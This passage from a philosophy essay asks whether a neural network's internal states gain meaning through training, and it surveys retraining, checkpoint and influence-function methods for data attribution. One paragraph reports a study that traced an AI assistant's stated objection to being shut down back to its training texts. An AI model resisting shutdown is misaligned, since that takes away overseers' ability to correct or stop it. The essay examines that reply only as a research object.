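Yetman's conditions are easier to apply than Dretske's because they need no training records. But features that always occur together can all meet them. If every metal object in the tests was a cylinder, the tests cannot show whether the network responds to metal or to cylinders. Testing echoes from a plastic cylinder and a metal box can separate the two. If the unit responds to the plastic cylinder, "metal" fits it less well, but we could also say that the unit represents metal and misrepresents the plastic cylinder. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent features of text or of the wider world.

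Baker and colleagues give another example of why a measure of information can't identify errors. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will at first reach to the left for things on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but they make mistakes. To count the reaching as an error, we need to know what the states were supposed to do.

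For the sonar unit, the number of errors depends on the content we assign. Suppose that the ten rock echoes that activate it all came from one awkward angle, at which there were no other rocks:

| What the unit is about | Rock echoes counted as errors | Cylinder echoes missed |
|---|---|---|
| The metal cylinder | 10 | 11 |
| The metal cylinder, or a rock at that angle | 0 | 11 |
| Whatever pattern in the 60 numbers activates it | 0 | 0 |

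Rupert objects to descriptions like the second. If someone says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, we could say that the speaker's inner state is about "John or Tom", but Rupert compares this to fitting a curve too closely to old data, which usually makes predictions about new data worse. This may be right for a one-time slip, but a trained network gives the same response to the same echo every time. If the awkward angle comes up again, the second description will therefore predict the unit's activity better than the first.

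The third description will do better still. The 60 numbers determine the unit's activation, so some pattern in them always matches it perfectly, even if nobody can state the pattern briefly. If we chose the content that left the fewest errors, we would choose the input pattern for every unit, and no state in any network would be mistaken.

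## How to find out which training facts shaped a state

If "metal", "cylinder" and some pattern in the 60 numbers all fit the sonar unit's present behavior, its training history might help us choose between them. But we need evidence about that history too. If the unit gained control of the "cylinder" output because it indicated metal, then its correlation with metal in the training data changed the weights, and no rival correlation changed them instead. An equipment quirk that appeared with every cylinder, for example, could have produced a rival correlation.

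To test whether a training fact shaped a state, an investigator can retrain the network on altered data, follow the state through copies of the network saved during training, or estimate how much each training example contributed to the state.

### Retraining with the correlation removed or reversed

The most direct test is to retrain the network from the same starting weights on data that lack the suspected correlation. To test the quirk, we could add it to the rock echoes too, so that it no longer predicts the label, and see whether a similar unit still develops. We could also reverse the correlation, so that the quirk appears in every rock echo and no cylinder echo. Both changes keep the amount of data the same. Deleting examples reduces it, so a deletion test also needs a comparison run with the same number of examples removed at random.

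When we remove a cue and retrain, another cue may take its place. In case B, input 2 supplies four fifths of the output. If we remove it and retrain, input 1's weight rises from 0.2 to 1, and the new unit makes no mistakes on the training data. From its score alone, we would think input 2 had never mattered. In case A, if we remove the perfect input, the other input's final weight is 0.8 instead of close to 0. A network retrained without a cue can do well even if the original network relied on that cue, so we have to compare the weights or the states as well as the scores.

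Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran tests of this kind on language models with up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. For each of four grammatical patterns, they compared a model trained on the whole text with one trained on the text without the sentences that contained the pattern. They tested whether each model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. One pattern concerns words like "anymore", which usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". At the largest size, removing the sentences with this pattern cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing would score 50%. The larger models still did well on sentences like "There are few cars" after filtering, perhaps because the filter missed some of them.

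Facts were harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia after deleting every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they also deleted sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5%, for a model trained on the full text, to 17.3%. The full model answered about 660 of the questions correctly, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong. The filtered model also got some right that the full model had missed. For example, deleting "Warsaw" removed a wrong answer that had been competing with "Prague" in questions about the Czech Republic.

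Sindlinger and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models learned from related evidence after researchers removed the direct examples. Misra and Mahowald (2024) took phrases like "a beautiful five days" out of the training text, and their models still learned to accept such phrases. But Oba and colleagues (2024) found that models did not learn how to use invented words from indirect evidence alone, so it is unclear how far related examples can substitute for direct ones.

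Two models can also differ by chance. Sindlinger and colleagues gave both models the same starting weights but put the data in a different order, and they trained only one pair for each setting, so some of the differences may come from the order. Internal states can vary a lot between runs, as responses to texture did in Hermann and Lampinen's two networks. For a fair test, we would train several networks with the cue and several without it, then check whether the two groups differ more than networks within the same group do. Hidden unit 7 in one run need not correspond to hidden unit 7 in another, so the comparison has to use a measure that works for any network, such as how strongly its most responsive unit reacts to the cue.

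### Following the state through saved checkpoints

Retraining can show that a cue mattered without showing when it mattered. To find out when, researchers use checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. In case A, a checkpoint from step 1 would show the early influence of input 2, which is gone by step 50. With the training data, we could also compute the average of error × input 2 at each checkpoint to see whether slightly increasing or decreasing the weight on input 2 would have lowered the loss at that point.

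Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tracked the effect of single examples during the training of a network like Saxe and colleagues', which learns broad categories before narrow ones. To estimate the influence of one example on another, they varied the weights slightly around each checkpoint and measured whether the losses on the two examples rose and fell together. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows. When it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made its predictions about sparrows worse.

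They checked this by retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training, and found a similar pattern. They also tried leaving an example out for only a short period, and the effect was largest when that period coincided with the estimated peak in the example's influence. So "the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows" may be true at one stage of training and false at another.

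Lee and colleagues then studied induction heads in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has contained "A B" and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". Tokens in repeated patterns began to influence one another differently around step 128. This influence grew for about 30,000 steps and then fell, which matches earlier findings about when Pythia models form these heads. In a further experiment, giving repeated patterns more weight just as the heads began to form sped up their formation much more than doing so earlier.

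Checkpoints alone show only that two things happened at the same time. If a head forms while the loss on repeated text is falling, the head may be causing the fall, or some other change may be causing both. The checkpoints also need to be close enough together. If we had only the checkpoints from steps 0 and 50 of case A, we would miss input 2's early influence.

### The influence function

Influence functions estimate what retraining would show without doing it. Statisticians developed them to study how much single data points affect a fitted model, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to neural networks. The formula for the influence of a training example z on a measured quantity f is:

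influence of z on f = −(gradient of f) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the loss on z)

- The measured quantity f can be anything that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test example, an output or a hidden activation. Its gradient is a list of how fast f changes as each weight rises.
- The gradient of the loss on z is the corresponding list for the example's own loss. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
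- The Hessian measures how steeply the average loss over all the examples curves as the weights move away from their trained values. If it curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights firmly in place and one example can't shift them far. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian takes this resistance into account.

The influence of z on f is the rate at which f changes as we give z slightly more weight in training. With n training examples, removing z means reducing its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in f is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

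Suppose a network has a single weight w, its output is w × input, and the loss is half the average squared error. The four training examples have inputs 1, 1, 2 and 2 and targets 1, 1, 2 and 0. The loss is lowest at w = 0.6, which gives an output of 1.8 for a new input of 3. We want to know how the last example, which conflicts with the others, affects that output.

The gradient of that output is 3, because raising w raises the output by three times as much. The Hessian is the average squared input, (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.5, so its inverse is 0.4. On the last example, the network's output is 1.2 and the target is 0, so the error is −1.2. The gradient of the loss is −(error × input) = −(−1.2 × 2) = 2.4. The influence is −3 × 0.4 × 2.4 = −2.88, so the formula predicts that removing the example will raise the output by 2.88/4 = 0.72.

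If we remove the example and retrain, w becomes 1 and the output becomes 3, a change of 1.2. The formula gets the direction right but predicts too small a change, because it assumes a tiny change in one example's weight, and we removed a quarter of the data. With 25 copies of each example, removing one copy of the last example would change the output by 0.0293, and the formula predicts 0.0288.

### How well the estimates match real training

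This is harder to do for a real network, because its weights may never reach the lowest loss, many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well, and the Hessian is too large to compute exactly. Koh and Liang tested the method on a small network that had not finished training to recognize handwritten digits. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test image had a correlation of 0.86. But they retrained each time from the network's existing weights, so the test gives little evidence about what would happen from a new random start.

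Koh and Liang also showed that the method can find causes that are hard to see in the finished weights. They took data on 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 children, so that three of the remaining four had returned to the hospital. They then trained a simple model on this data to predict whether a patient would return, and it made wrong predictions about many children. The weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But when they calculated the influence of every patient on one wrong prediction, the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient.

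*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximate Hessian to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. One reply studied was an AI assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts mainly shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, they shared its theme, and the most influential was a passage of fiction about a lonely computer named Hal. However, a text's influence fell to almost nothing if its key phrases came in the opposite order.

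Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a quantity that describes how the weights would respond if they had to stay close to their trained values, rather than by retraining models of this size. They expected the method to miss larger reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, which a history of an internal state has to include. They searched only part of the training text and considered only pretraining. According to *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), the original formula is unsuitable for tracing a fine-tuned model's behavior back to its pretraining data.

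In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on facts whose training sources they knew. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on documents stating invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so the model could have learned these facts only from those documents. They measured the share of documents stating a fact that each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, the method TRAK found about 90% of the documents, but with 50 per fact it found less than 10%. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used, fell from 70% to 45%. Searching for matching words worked well throughout, since the invented names were easy to match.

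Yu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the usual loss for language models. The gradient for a token includes a factor of 1 minus the probability that the model gives that token. If the finished model gives a probability of 0.99 to the token that states the fact, this factor divides the token's gradient by 100, even if the token changed the weights a great deal when the model first trained on it. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised one method's score from 1% to 100% in one setting.

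Some of the low scores may be correct, though. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, even though together they taught the model the fact. An influence of nearly zero could then be correct for each document and still mislead anyone who wants to know where the model learned the fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of their retraining experiment. They used only cases where the full model had an ability that the filtered model lacked, so the removed sentences must have mattered, apart from chance differences between runs. They then counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence were among those removed. The share reached 86% for the pattern in "There are few cars", but at most 30% for words like "himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the other top-ten sentences were still relevant.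 For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to prefer "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reviews other studies of language models, which found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually deleting or reweighting examples. An influence score is therefore a reason to suspect that an example mattered, and retraining without the example is a way to check.

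### Tracing an internal state

Most of these methods trace an output or a loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* doesn't count them as tools for analyzing a network's mechanisms, because they attribute behavior to the data without examining the computation in between. But the formula works for any measured quantity, and Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied it to induction heads. They measured a score for how well a head does its job and included only that head's weights.

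Chen and colleagues then retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, changing the data only during the period when the heads form. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while leaving out the same number at random had almost no effect. Duplicating the influential examples made the heads form sooner. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the influential examples were deleted or duplicated, and they still developed when 95% of the examples in that period were left out. The influential examples therefore affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed, and much of the remaining text could evidently also lead to their formation.

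Chen and colleagues also found influential examples spread evenly through training, whereas Lee and colleagues found that the timing of repeated patterns mattered. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues took influential examples from earlier and later stages and used them all in the same period. They therefore tested whether the stage an example came from matters, not whether it matters when the network learns from it.

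Training can also change a head's behavior by changing other parts of the network that the head depends on. Chen and colleagues' method leaves out these indirect effects. If we traced a hidden unit in the sonar network the same way, counting only its 60 incoming weights, we would miss any example that affected the unit mainly by changing its outgoing weight, which affects how the incoming weights change.

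### From influential examples to the fact that mattered

The training examples that most influenced induction heads included database records, XML code and a meaningless string, "Aczg", repeated over and over. The heads clearly aren't about "Aczg" itself. The examples all involve repetition, but the ranking doesn't identify this property, so a person has to find it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) raises the same problem and proposes a partial remedy, which it applies to a model's tendency to refuse requests. It fits a simple formula that predicts refusal from a few internal features, then estimates how each fine-tuning example changes that formula.

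A better way to identify the property is to make new examples that share it, and little else, with the originals. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract the repetitive patterns from the influential texts and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the smallest model's head score from 0.432 to 0.485 by the end of the period, and it helped the larger models too. This is evidence that the repetition mattered more than the subject matter.

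If such a test succeeds, it shows that a regularity in the data helped give the state its connections, which makes that regularity a structuring cause. This supports Dretske's third condition, that learning in this same system gave the state its control. If changing only the relation between a cue and the label changes the result, the test also supports part of the fourth, that the state gained control because of what it indicated. But the test doesn't give the state a meaning, because an influence score contains no standard of error. In the one-weight network, the score of −2.88 would be the same whether the last target was a typing mistake or the only correct one.

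The tests also can't separate properties that always occurred together in training, as metal and the cylindrical shape did in Gorman and Sejnowski's data. Retraining the network with echoes from a plastic cylinder might show which of the two a network learns more readily when they don't always occur together. But the retrained network would have a different history, so the result wouldn't show which property shaped the original network's states.

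## Whether gradient training gives a state a function

Retraining can show that a regularity in the data helped to build a state's connections, but it doesn't show when the state is in error. Dretske used a state's function to set the standard for error, and many philosophers have followed him. A learning-history account of networks therefore works only if gradient descent can give states functions.

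In a 2024 paper on functions in biology, the philosopher Justin Garson notes that a trait's function helps explain why the trait is there, and that the trait can fail to perform it. Zebras, for example, have stripes partly because stripes deter biting flies. Garson thinks that history accounts for both features, because a trait's past determines whether it has a function, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. In a thinner sense of "function", any activity that a thing's structure allows is one of its functions. A crushed kneecap doesn't malfunction in this sense, because it just allows different movements from before. A hidden unit's functions in the thin sense are determined by the network's present weights, but they include everything we might want to call the unit's mistakes.

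### Being there because of an effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out a definition that the philosopher Larry Wright offered in the 1970s: the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Gradient descent seems to produce functions of this kind. Suppose a hidden unit is active for cylinder echoes, and the "cylinder" output is too low for them. Gradient descent strengthens the connection from the unit to that output because doing so reduces the loss. The strong connection keeps the loss low, and it is there because it does so.

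However, the definition counts too many things as functions. Wright conceded a counterexample in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current pass through him, and he keeps gripping because it does, but conducting the current isn't the function of his grip. A ball rolling down a hill, a common picture of gradient descent, raises the same problem. The ball moves in the direction that lowers its height, as the weights move in the direction that lowers the loss. Yet the ball's position at the bottom has no function, and nothing malfunctions if someone kicks the ball back up the slope. Any account that gives functions to trained weights has to explain why the ball is different.

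### Functions that require copying

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander's classic "selected effects" account rules out the ball by requiring reproduction. Neander defines an organ's proper function as whatever organs of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and led natural selection to favor the genes behind the organ. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, and not of thumping, because pumping helped those ancestors leave more descendants and thumping did not.

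A network trained by gradient descent has no ancestors or descendants. Take a network with one weight of 0.4, an input of 1 and a target of 1, and let the loss be half the squared error, which is 0.18. We could improve the network by making two copies, changing the weight to 0.7 in one and 0.1 in the other, and deleting the copy with the higher loss. The losses are 0.045 and 0.405, so we would keep the copy with 0.7. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 also takes the weight to 0.7, because the error is 0.6 and half of that is added to the weight. But it never creates a network with a weight of 0.1, so the weight of 0.7 was not selected over an alternative.

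The main argument that gradient descent isn't selection concerns the order of events. In evolution, variants arise first, and their effects then determine which of them remain. Gradient descent uses the calculated effect of a change to produce a single variant, which has no rivals. If functions require a history of copying, a hidden unit in an ordinary network has no function, even if copying and deletion could have produced a network with exactly the same weights.

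Millikan's account offers one way around this. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, don't reproduce, but Garson describes how Brandon Conley applies the account to them. A synapse can have a "derived" function if a mechanism with a function produced it, in the right way, as a means of performing that function. A hidden unit might similarly derive a function from the training procedure. But the brain's mechanisms for shaping synapses got their function from natural selection, whereas the training procedure exists because people wanted to train networks. The hidden unit's function would then depend on people's purposes, a dependence Dretske wanted to avoid.

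### Functions that require competition

Garson sees no good reason to require that a trait be copied to have a function. On his generalized account, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or its differential retention in a population. Nerve cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of their size, shape or connections. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and keep using the piercing one. This account does as well as the classic one at showing how functions explain traits and how traits can fail to perform them, without requiring copying.

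Rocks on a beach are the obvious counterexample. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but withstanding the waves is not the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first replied that the rocks don't form a population, because one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile grind each other down. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, and critics replied with rockfalls and rock tumblers. In the 2024 paper he also requires members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects because each one's use of a common resource helps or hinders the others' use of it. Two mice running for the same piece of food meet this condition, but tumbling rocks don't, because they damage each other without using up something they all need.

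If we treat the whole network as the individual, there is only one, so it belongs to no population. Developers sometimes train several networks and keep the best, which is a form of differential retention. But this keeps or discards whole networks, so a hidden unit that contributes nothing survives along with the useful ones.

The connections inside a single network fit Garson's condition better, and the remaining error can serve as the shared resource. In case B, input 2 removes most of the error before input 1 can learn from it, and in case A, the perfect input gradually takes over from the imperfect one. The condition allows for cooperation as well as competition, and connections can also help each other. For example, a hidden unit's incoming weight can change only when its outgoing weight isn't zero.

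Retention is the weak point, because every connection in the sonar network lasts throughout training and only its strength changes. Some developers prune connections with weights near zero, but ordinary training removes none. In Garson's own example of the infant, though, learning reinforces one tendency to cry more than another without having to eliminate either. If a strengthened tendency counts as retained, a strengthened connection should too. A critic could still object that leftover error is a quantity in a calculation and not something that connections use the way animals use water. But each connection's share of the error depends on how much the others have removed, and the rocks don't depend on one another in this way.

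Even if some connections get functions in this way, others don't. If input 1's weight in case B starts at 0.6, it ends at 0.68, but almost all of that strength comes from the random start, and training never favored that part for its effects. The timing of selection also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some accounts of function count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. By that standard, the weight on input 2 in case A may have a function at step 1 but not at step 50.

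### Whether lowering the loss is enough

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training counts as selection for the purpose of explaining content. Weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist, just as biological traits that increase fitness are, so a configuration's function depends on how it helps reduce the loss. The crucial difference, they say, is that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this matters, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

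They are probably right about randomness. Even if mutations had tended to be useful, hearts would still have helped our ancestors by pumping blood. But the lack of rivals remains a problem. A weight configuration in training doesn't outlast its competitors, because the next step replaces it with a slightly better one. Their appeal to a goal also doesn't exclude the rolling ball, which has a lowest point to reach and can go off course.

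Another problem is that Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to weights, while their hypothesis is that activations represent the world. The update rule can help connect the two. It changes a hidden unit's outgoing weight in proportion to the average of error times activation, so the weight grows because the unit was active when the output needed to be higher. We can then say that the unit's activity, and not only the weight, is there to raise that output on such occasions. That still leaves open how to describe those occasions.

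### Functions from feedback

Nicholas Shea, in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, requires that some process has stabilized what a system does. That process can be natural selection, the behavior's contribution to keeping the system in existence, or learning from feedback. The sonar network learned from feedback on its outputs, though it hasn't reproduced and giving the right verdict doesn't keep it running as finding food keeps an animal alive. Learning from feedback requires neither rivals nor copies. It also distinguishes the network from the ball, which produces no outputs to compare with a target.

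Shea applies this test to what the whole system achieves, such as sorting echoes by their source. On this account, an internal state gets its content from how it contributes to that achievement. Hidden units can therefore have different functions, whereas saying only that each state's function is to reduce the loss would give them all the same one. Hearts and kidneys both help animals survive, but hearts do it by pumping blood and kidneys by filtering it. Likewise, one hidden unit may contribute to correct sorting by raising the "cylinder" output for certain echoes, and another by lowering it for others.

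How many AI systems meet the feedback condition depends on how they learn. Rothschild argues that learning from evaluative feedback underlies a surprisingly wide range of them, though he is interested in what this implies about human learning and not in functions. In the standard case, people supply the correct answers in advance, as they did for the sonar echoes. Rothschild's main point is that the targets can come from elsewhere:

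- A language model in pretraining gets its targets from the text itself.
- An image generator learns from pictures to which the training procedure has added random noise. It has to predict the noise, which the procedure knows. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, the trained network can then make a new picture.
- A chess program finds out only at the end of a game whether it won, which doesn't show which moves were good. So it learns to predict how promising each position is, and its targets come partly from its own estimates later in the game.

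Some learning methods, such as clustering, don't work like this, because they sort data into groups without any correct answers. Rothschild also warns that almost any problem has some evaluative signal in principle, and that the achievement is finding one good enough to learn from. But if he is right about the systems he discusses, Shea's condition covers most of the networks that people now argue about.

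This may not be the same kind of feedback that animals get. Rothschild quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who said that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". Rothschild agrees that animals don't receive labeled examples, but replies that they may construct something similar, since each moment of experience can correct the brain's prediction of it. Dopamine signals in mammals' brains also track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got.

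### Learning, evolution or design

For Dretske, learning during an individual's life can make meaning a cause of behavior, while evolution and an engineer's design can't. He excluded the moth because nothing its cells indicated during its own life had affected their connections. A finished network is somewhat like the moth, since its weights were in place before anyone used it and usually don't change afterward, but during training its own activations changed its connections. If we train two sonar networks with identical starting weights, one on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels, they end up different, and nothing they started with explains the difference.

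Gradient descent works on a single network rather than a population, which even helps here. Garson suspects that natural selection explains why zebras in general have stripes but not why a particular zebra, Amadi, has them. Amadi's stripes have to do with its development and the genes it inherited from its parents. Gradient descent does explain why a particular network has its weights, and Dretske needed to explain an individual's behavior.

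Engineers shape a network's training more than anyone shapes a wild animal's learning, since they choose the network's structure, the examples and the loss, but they don't choose its internal states. The person who connects a thermostat knows that its metal strip indicates temperature, whereas Gorman and Sejnowski chose to use 12 hidden units without choosing what each would respond to. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary bank whose network, SmartCredit, gives an applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. She asks what the number 13,483 means as the output of a unit in the middle of the network, and the bank can't tell her. With other training examples, the same starting network could have learned to judge people's political affiliation. So nobody's knowledge of what the unit meant explains its connections.

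The standard of success is the difficult part, because people supply that too. Cappelen and Dever mention wasps that people train to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar. Finding explosives is the trainers' goal, but the sugar works as a reward because wasps needed food before anyone trained them. A network doesn't need a low loss for anything. If its errors are errors only by the standard of the people who made the labels, then its functions come from people's purposes, as a doorbell's do.

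Cappelen and Dever say an AI system's purpose might come from its designers' intentions, from whatever corresponds to survival for the system, or from the goals of the people and the system taken together. They leave the choice open, but suggest choosing whichever would give interpreters the most knowledge. Dretske couldn't accept that method, because it makes meaning depend on interpreters. The question has also come up for language models. A talk at Umeå University applied the theory to Word2Vec, an early method of turning words into lists of numbers, and took up the debate over how far intentions determine what an artifact is for.

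Garson's work suggests a reply. He allows that minds can help create a function, as when animals choose their mates, without the function depending on what anyone thinks. Once the designers have set the loss and the labels, the weight updates depend only on activations and errors. Suppose someone accidentally swaps all the "M" and "R" labels. The designers intend the "M" output to signal a cylinder, but training makes it signal a rock. If we think the trained network is faulty, we are basing the output's function on the designers' intentions, whereas if we think it learned perfectly from wrong labels, we are basing the function on training.

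Either answer is reasonable for the output, which has an official meaning. A hidden unit's function is harder to derive from intentions, because nobody had any intentions about that unit in particular. If it has a function, the more direct source is the training that shaped it. Training is therefore closest to individual learning in which people set the rewards, like that of Dretske's rat. But unlike the rat, the network has no needs of its own that make the reward a reward. Someone who thinks functions must serve the system that has them can reasonably deny that training gives the hidden unit one.

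### The objection that functions presuppose use

Yiling Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more general difficulty. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation. But selection can give a state content only if the state guides behavior in a system already organized to use it, and Wu argues that such a system already represents things. Calling the organization innate only moves the problem back to the ancestors, who must have acquired it somehow. Wu finds the same gap in Dretske's account, because a state can acquire the function of indicating something only if the system already has the right causal arrangement, and in Shea's requirement that a state belong to a suitable architecture. Wu argues only that these theories don't explain how a system first comes to represent anything, not that they are wrong about what gives a representation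 its particular content.

Artificial networks are a good test of this because we know exactly how they begin. Before training, each hidden unit in the sonar network already influences the output, but this "use" consists of multiplying the unit's activation by a random number and adding the result to others. Nobody would say the output unit already treats the activation as being about metal. Training can therefore begin without any use that is sensitive to content, so the regress doesn't start.

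Wu can answer that, in that case, training has produced only a better statistical encoding, a state tuned to patterns in the data. For Wu, a state is a representation only if it stands for something, the system uses it in a way that depends on what it stands for, and a mismatch counts as a failure within the system's own organization. Dretske would say that the second requirement is met when the use came about because of what the state indicated. Wu asks for more, but it isn't clear what that could be. The sonar network's output unit responds only to numbers, but nerve cells also respond only to the physical properties of the signals they receive, so requiring direct sensitivity to content would exclude brains too.

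The objection does show that having a function isn't enough to make something a representation. A heart has a function and can fail to perform it, but it doesn't represent blood. So even if training gave the "metal" unit the function of raising the "cylinder" output for certain echoes, and the unit fails when it does so for a rock, we would still need a reason to think that the unit represents metal. On Dretske's account, the reason would be that the unit gained its influence because it indicated metal.

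## Whether a language model's states are about words or the world

Even if training gave a state its function because of what the state indicated, the state usually correlated with several things, and we still have to decide which of them it is supposed to track. In a language model, the candidates are often a fact and what people write about it. A state that leads the model to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland might be about Warsaw being the capital, or about which word tends to follow "the capital of Poland is".

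### The frog and the fly

Philosophers call this problem the indeterminacy of content, and their usual example is a frog. The frog flicks its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past, and around a pond most of those things are flies. The state in the frog's visual system that triggers the tongue could be about flies, food, or small dark moving things. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet thrown by an experimenter, the state is mistaken if it is about flies or food, but accurate if it is about small dark moving things.

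The frog's present behavior fits all three. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, answers using Shea's idea that a past process stabilized the behavior. Frogs kept snapping because the things they caught fed them. A target's size and color explain why a frog snaps at it, but not why the habit survived. A snap therefore succeeds when it catches a fly, or something nutritious.

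The habit would have survived just as well if the small dark things had been edible beetles, but not if they had been flies with no food value. This favors "food" over "fly". That reasoning, however, could also lead us to "food that isn't poisonous", and then to ever narrower descriptions. Lockery and Stich had the same worry about the bird whose state might represent only the poisonous monarchs.

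We can choose between descriptions of a frog's states only because we know roughly what keeps frogs alive. For a network, we know the rule that changes the weights, so we can ask which of two correlated properties affects the updates.

### A system that has only text

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually starts replying in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller think that a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

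Dretske's strict notion of indication gives them some support. Williams points out that people constantly write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" in a text doesn't guarantee that a coconut was near the writer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think a language model's lack of direct contact with the world matters less than it seems. They hold that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and if a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the text. We learn about quarks and ancient cities through other people's words too. They call this connection between a state and the world "referential grounding".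 Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind of connection, but objects that the term only redescribes the connection without establishing it. Any answer to that objection has to come from the second condition, which is meant to explain how the connection comes about.

A model can also be connected to the world without selection. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that the words in a model's inputs have histories that connect them to what they refer to, so the inputs aren't bare strings of symbols. The "Warsaw" in a training text refers to Warsaw because of how people have used the name. If the model's own "Warsaw" belongs to the same history, the model's answer can be false even if nothing inside the model tracks the truth. This would explain how a model's words refer to things, but not what a hidden activation is supposed to track.

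In an experiment that Williams discusses, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave language models a prompt that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular list of numbers to the activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers while the models were processing other countries, the models tended to produce the right capitals, such as "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. In 37% of cases the addition had no effect. Where it worked, it influenced the output systematically, but the numbers might stand for the relation between a country and its capital or for the relation between two words that writers often put together.

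### Williams's argument

Williams is interested in structural correspondence, in which the relations among a model's states mirror the relations among other things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. His argument also applies to a single state that correlates with two things:

1. A correspondence isn't enough for representation, because correspondences are everywhere. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The system must also use the correspondence, in a way that helps explain its success.
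2. We therefore need to know what counts as success. We can describe a model's task as answering questions correctly or as predicting the most probable next word.
3. The two tasks can come apart. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". A model trained before the move answers "Warsaw". It has failed at the first task and succeeded at the second.
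4. To decide which task is the model's own, we ask what stabilized its habits of answering, as we did with the frog.
5. In pretraining, the probability of the next word given the preceding words drives the updates. If a false continuation is the likely one, its falsehood makes no difference.
6. In fine-tuning on judged answers, people compare pairs of answers, often by standards such as helpfulness and honesty. Their choices train a reward model, a second network that scores answers in their place, and the scores then adjust the language model. False answers score worse because they are false.
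7. A model with only pretraining therefore has the task of producing probable text, while fine-tuning can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

We can check step 5 against the update rule. Suppose developers pretrain a new model after the move, and 95 of every 100 sentences about Poland's capital still say "Warsaw". Once the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95, its error is 0.05 on those 95 sentences and −0.95 on the other 5. The average error is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, so on average training no longer pushes the weights in either direction. The average would also be 0 if Poland had never moved its capital and 5 of every 100 sentences were mistaken.

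### From the model's task to its states

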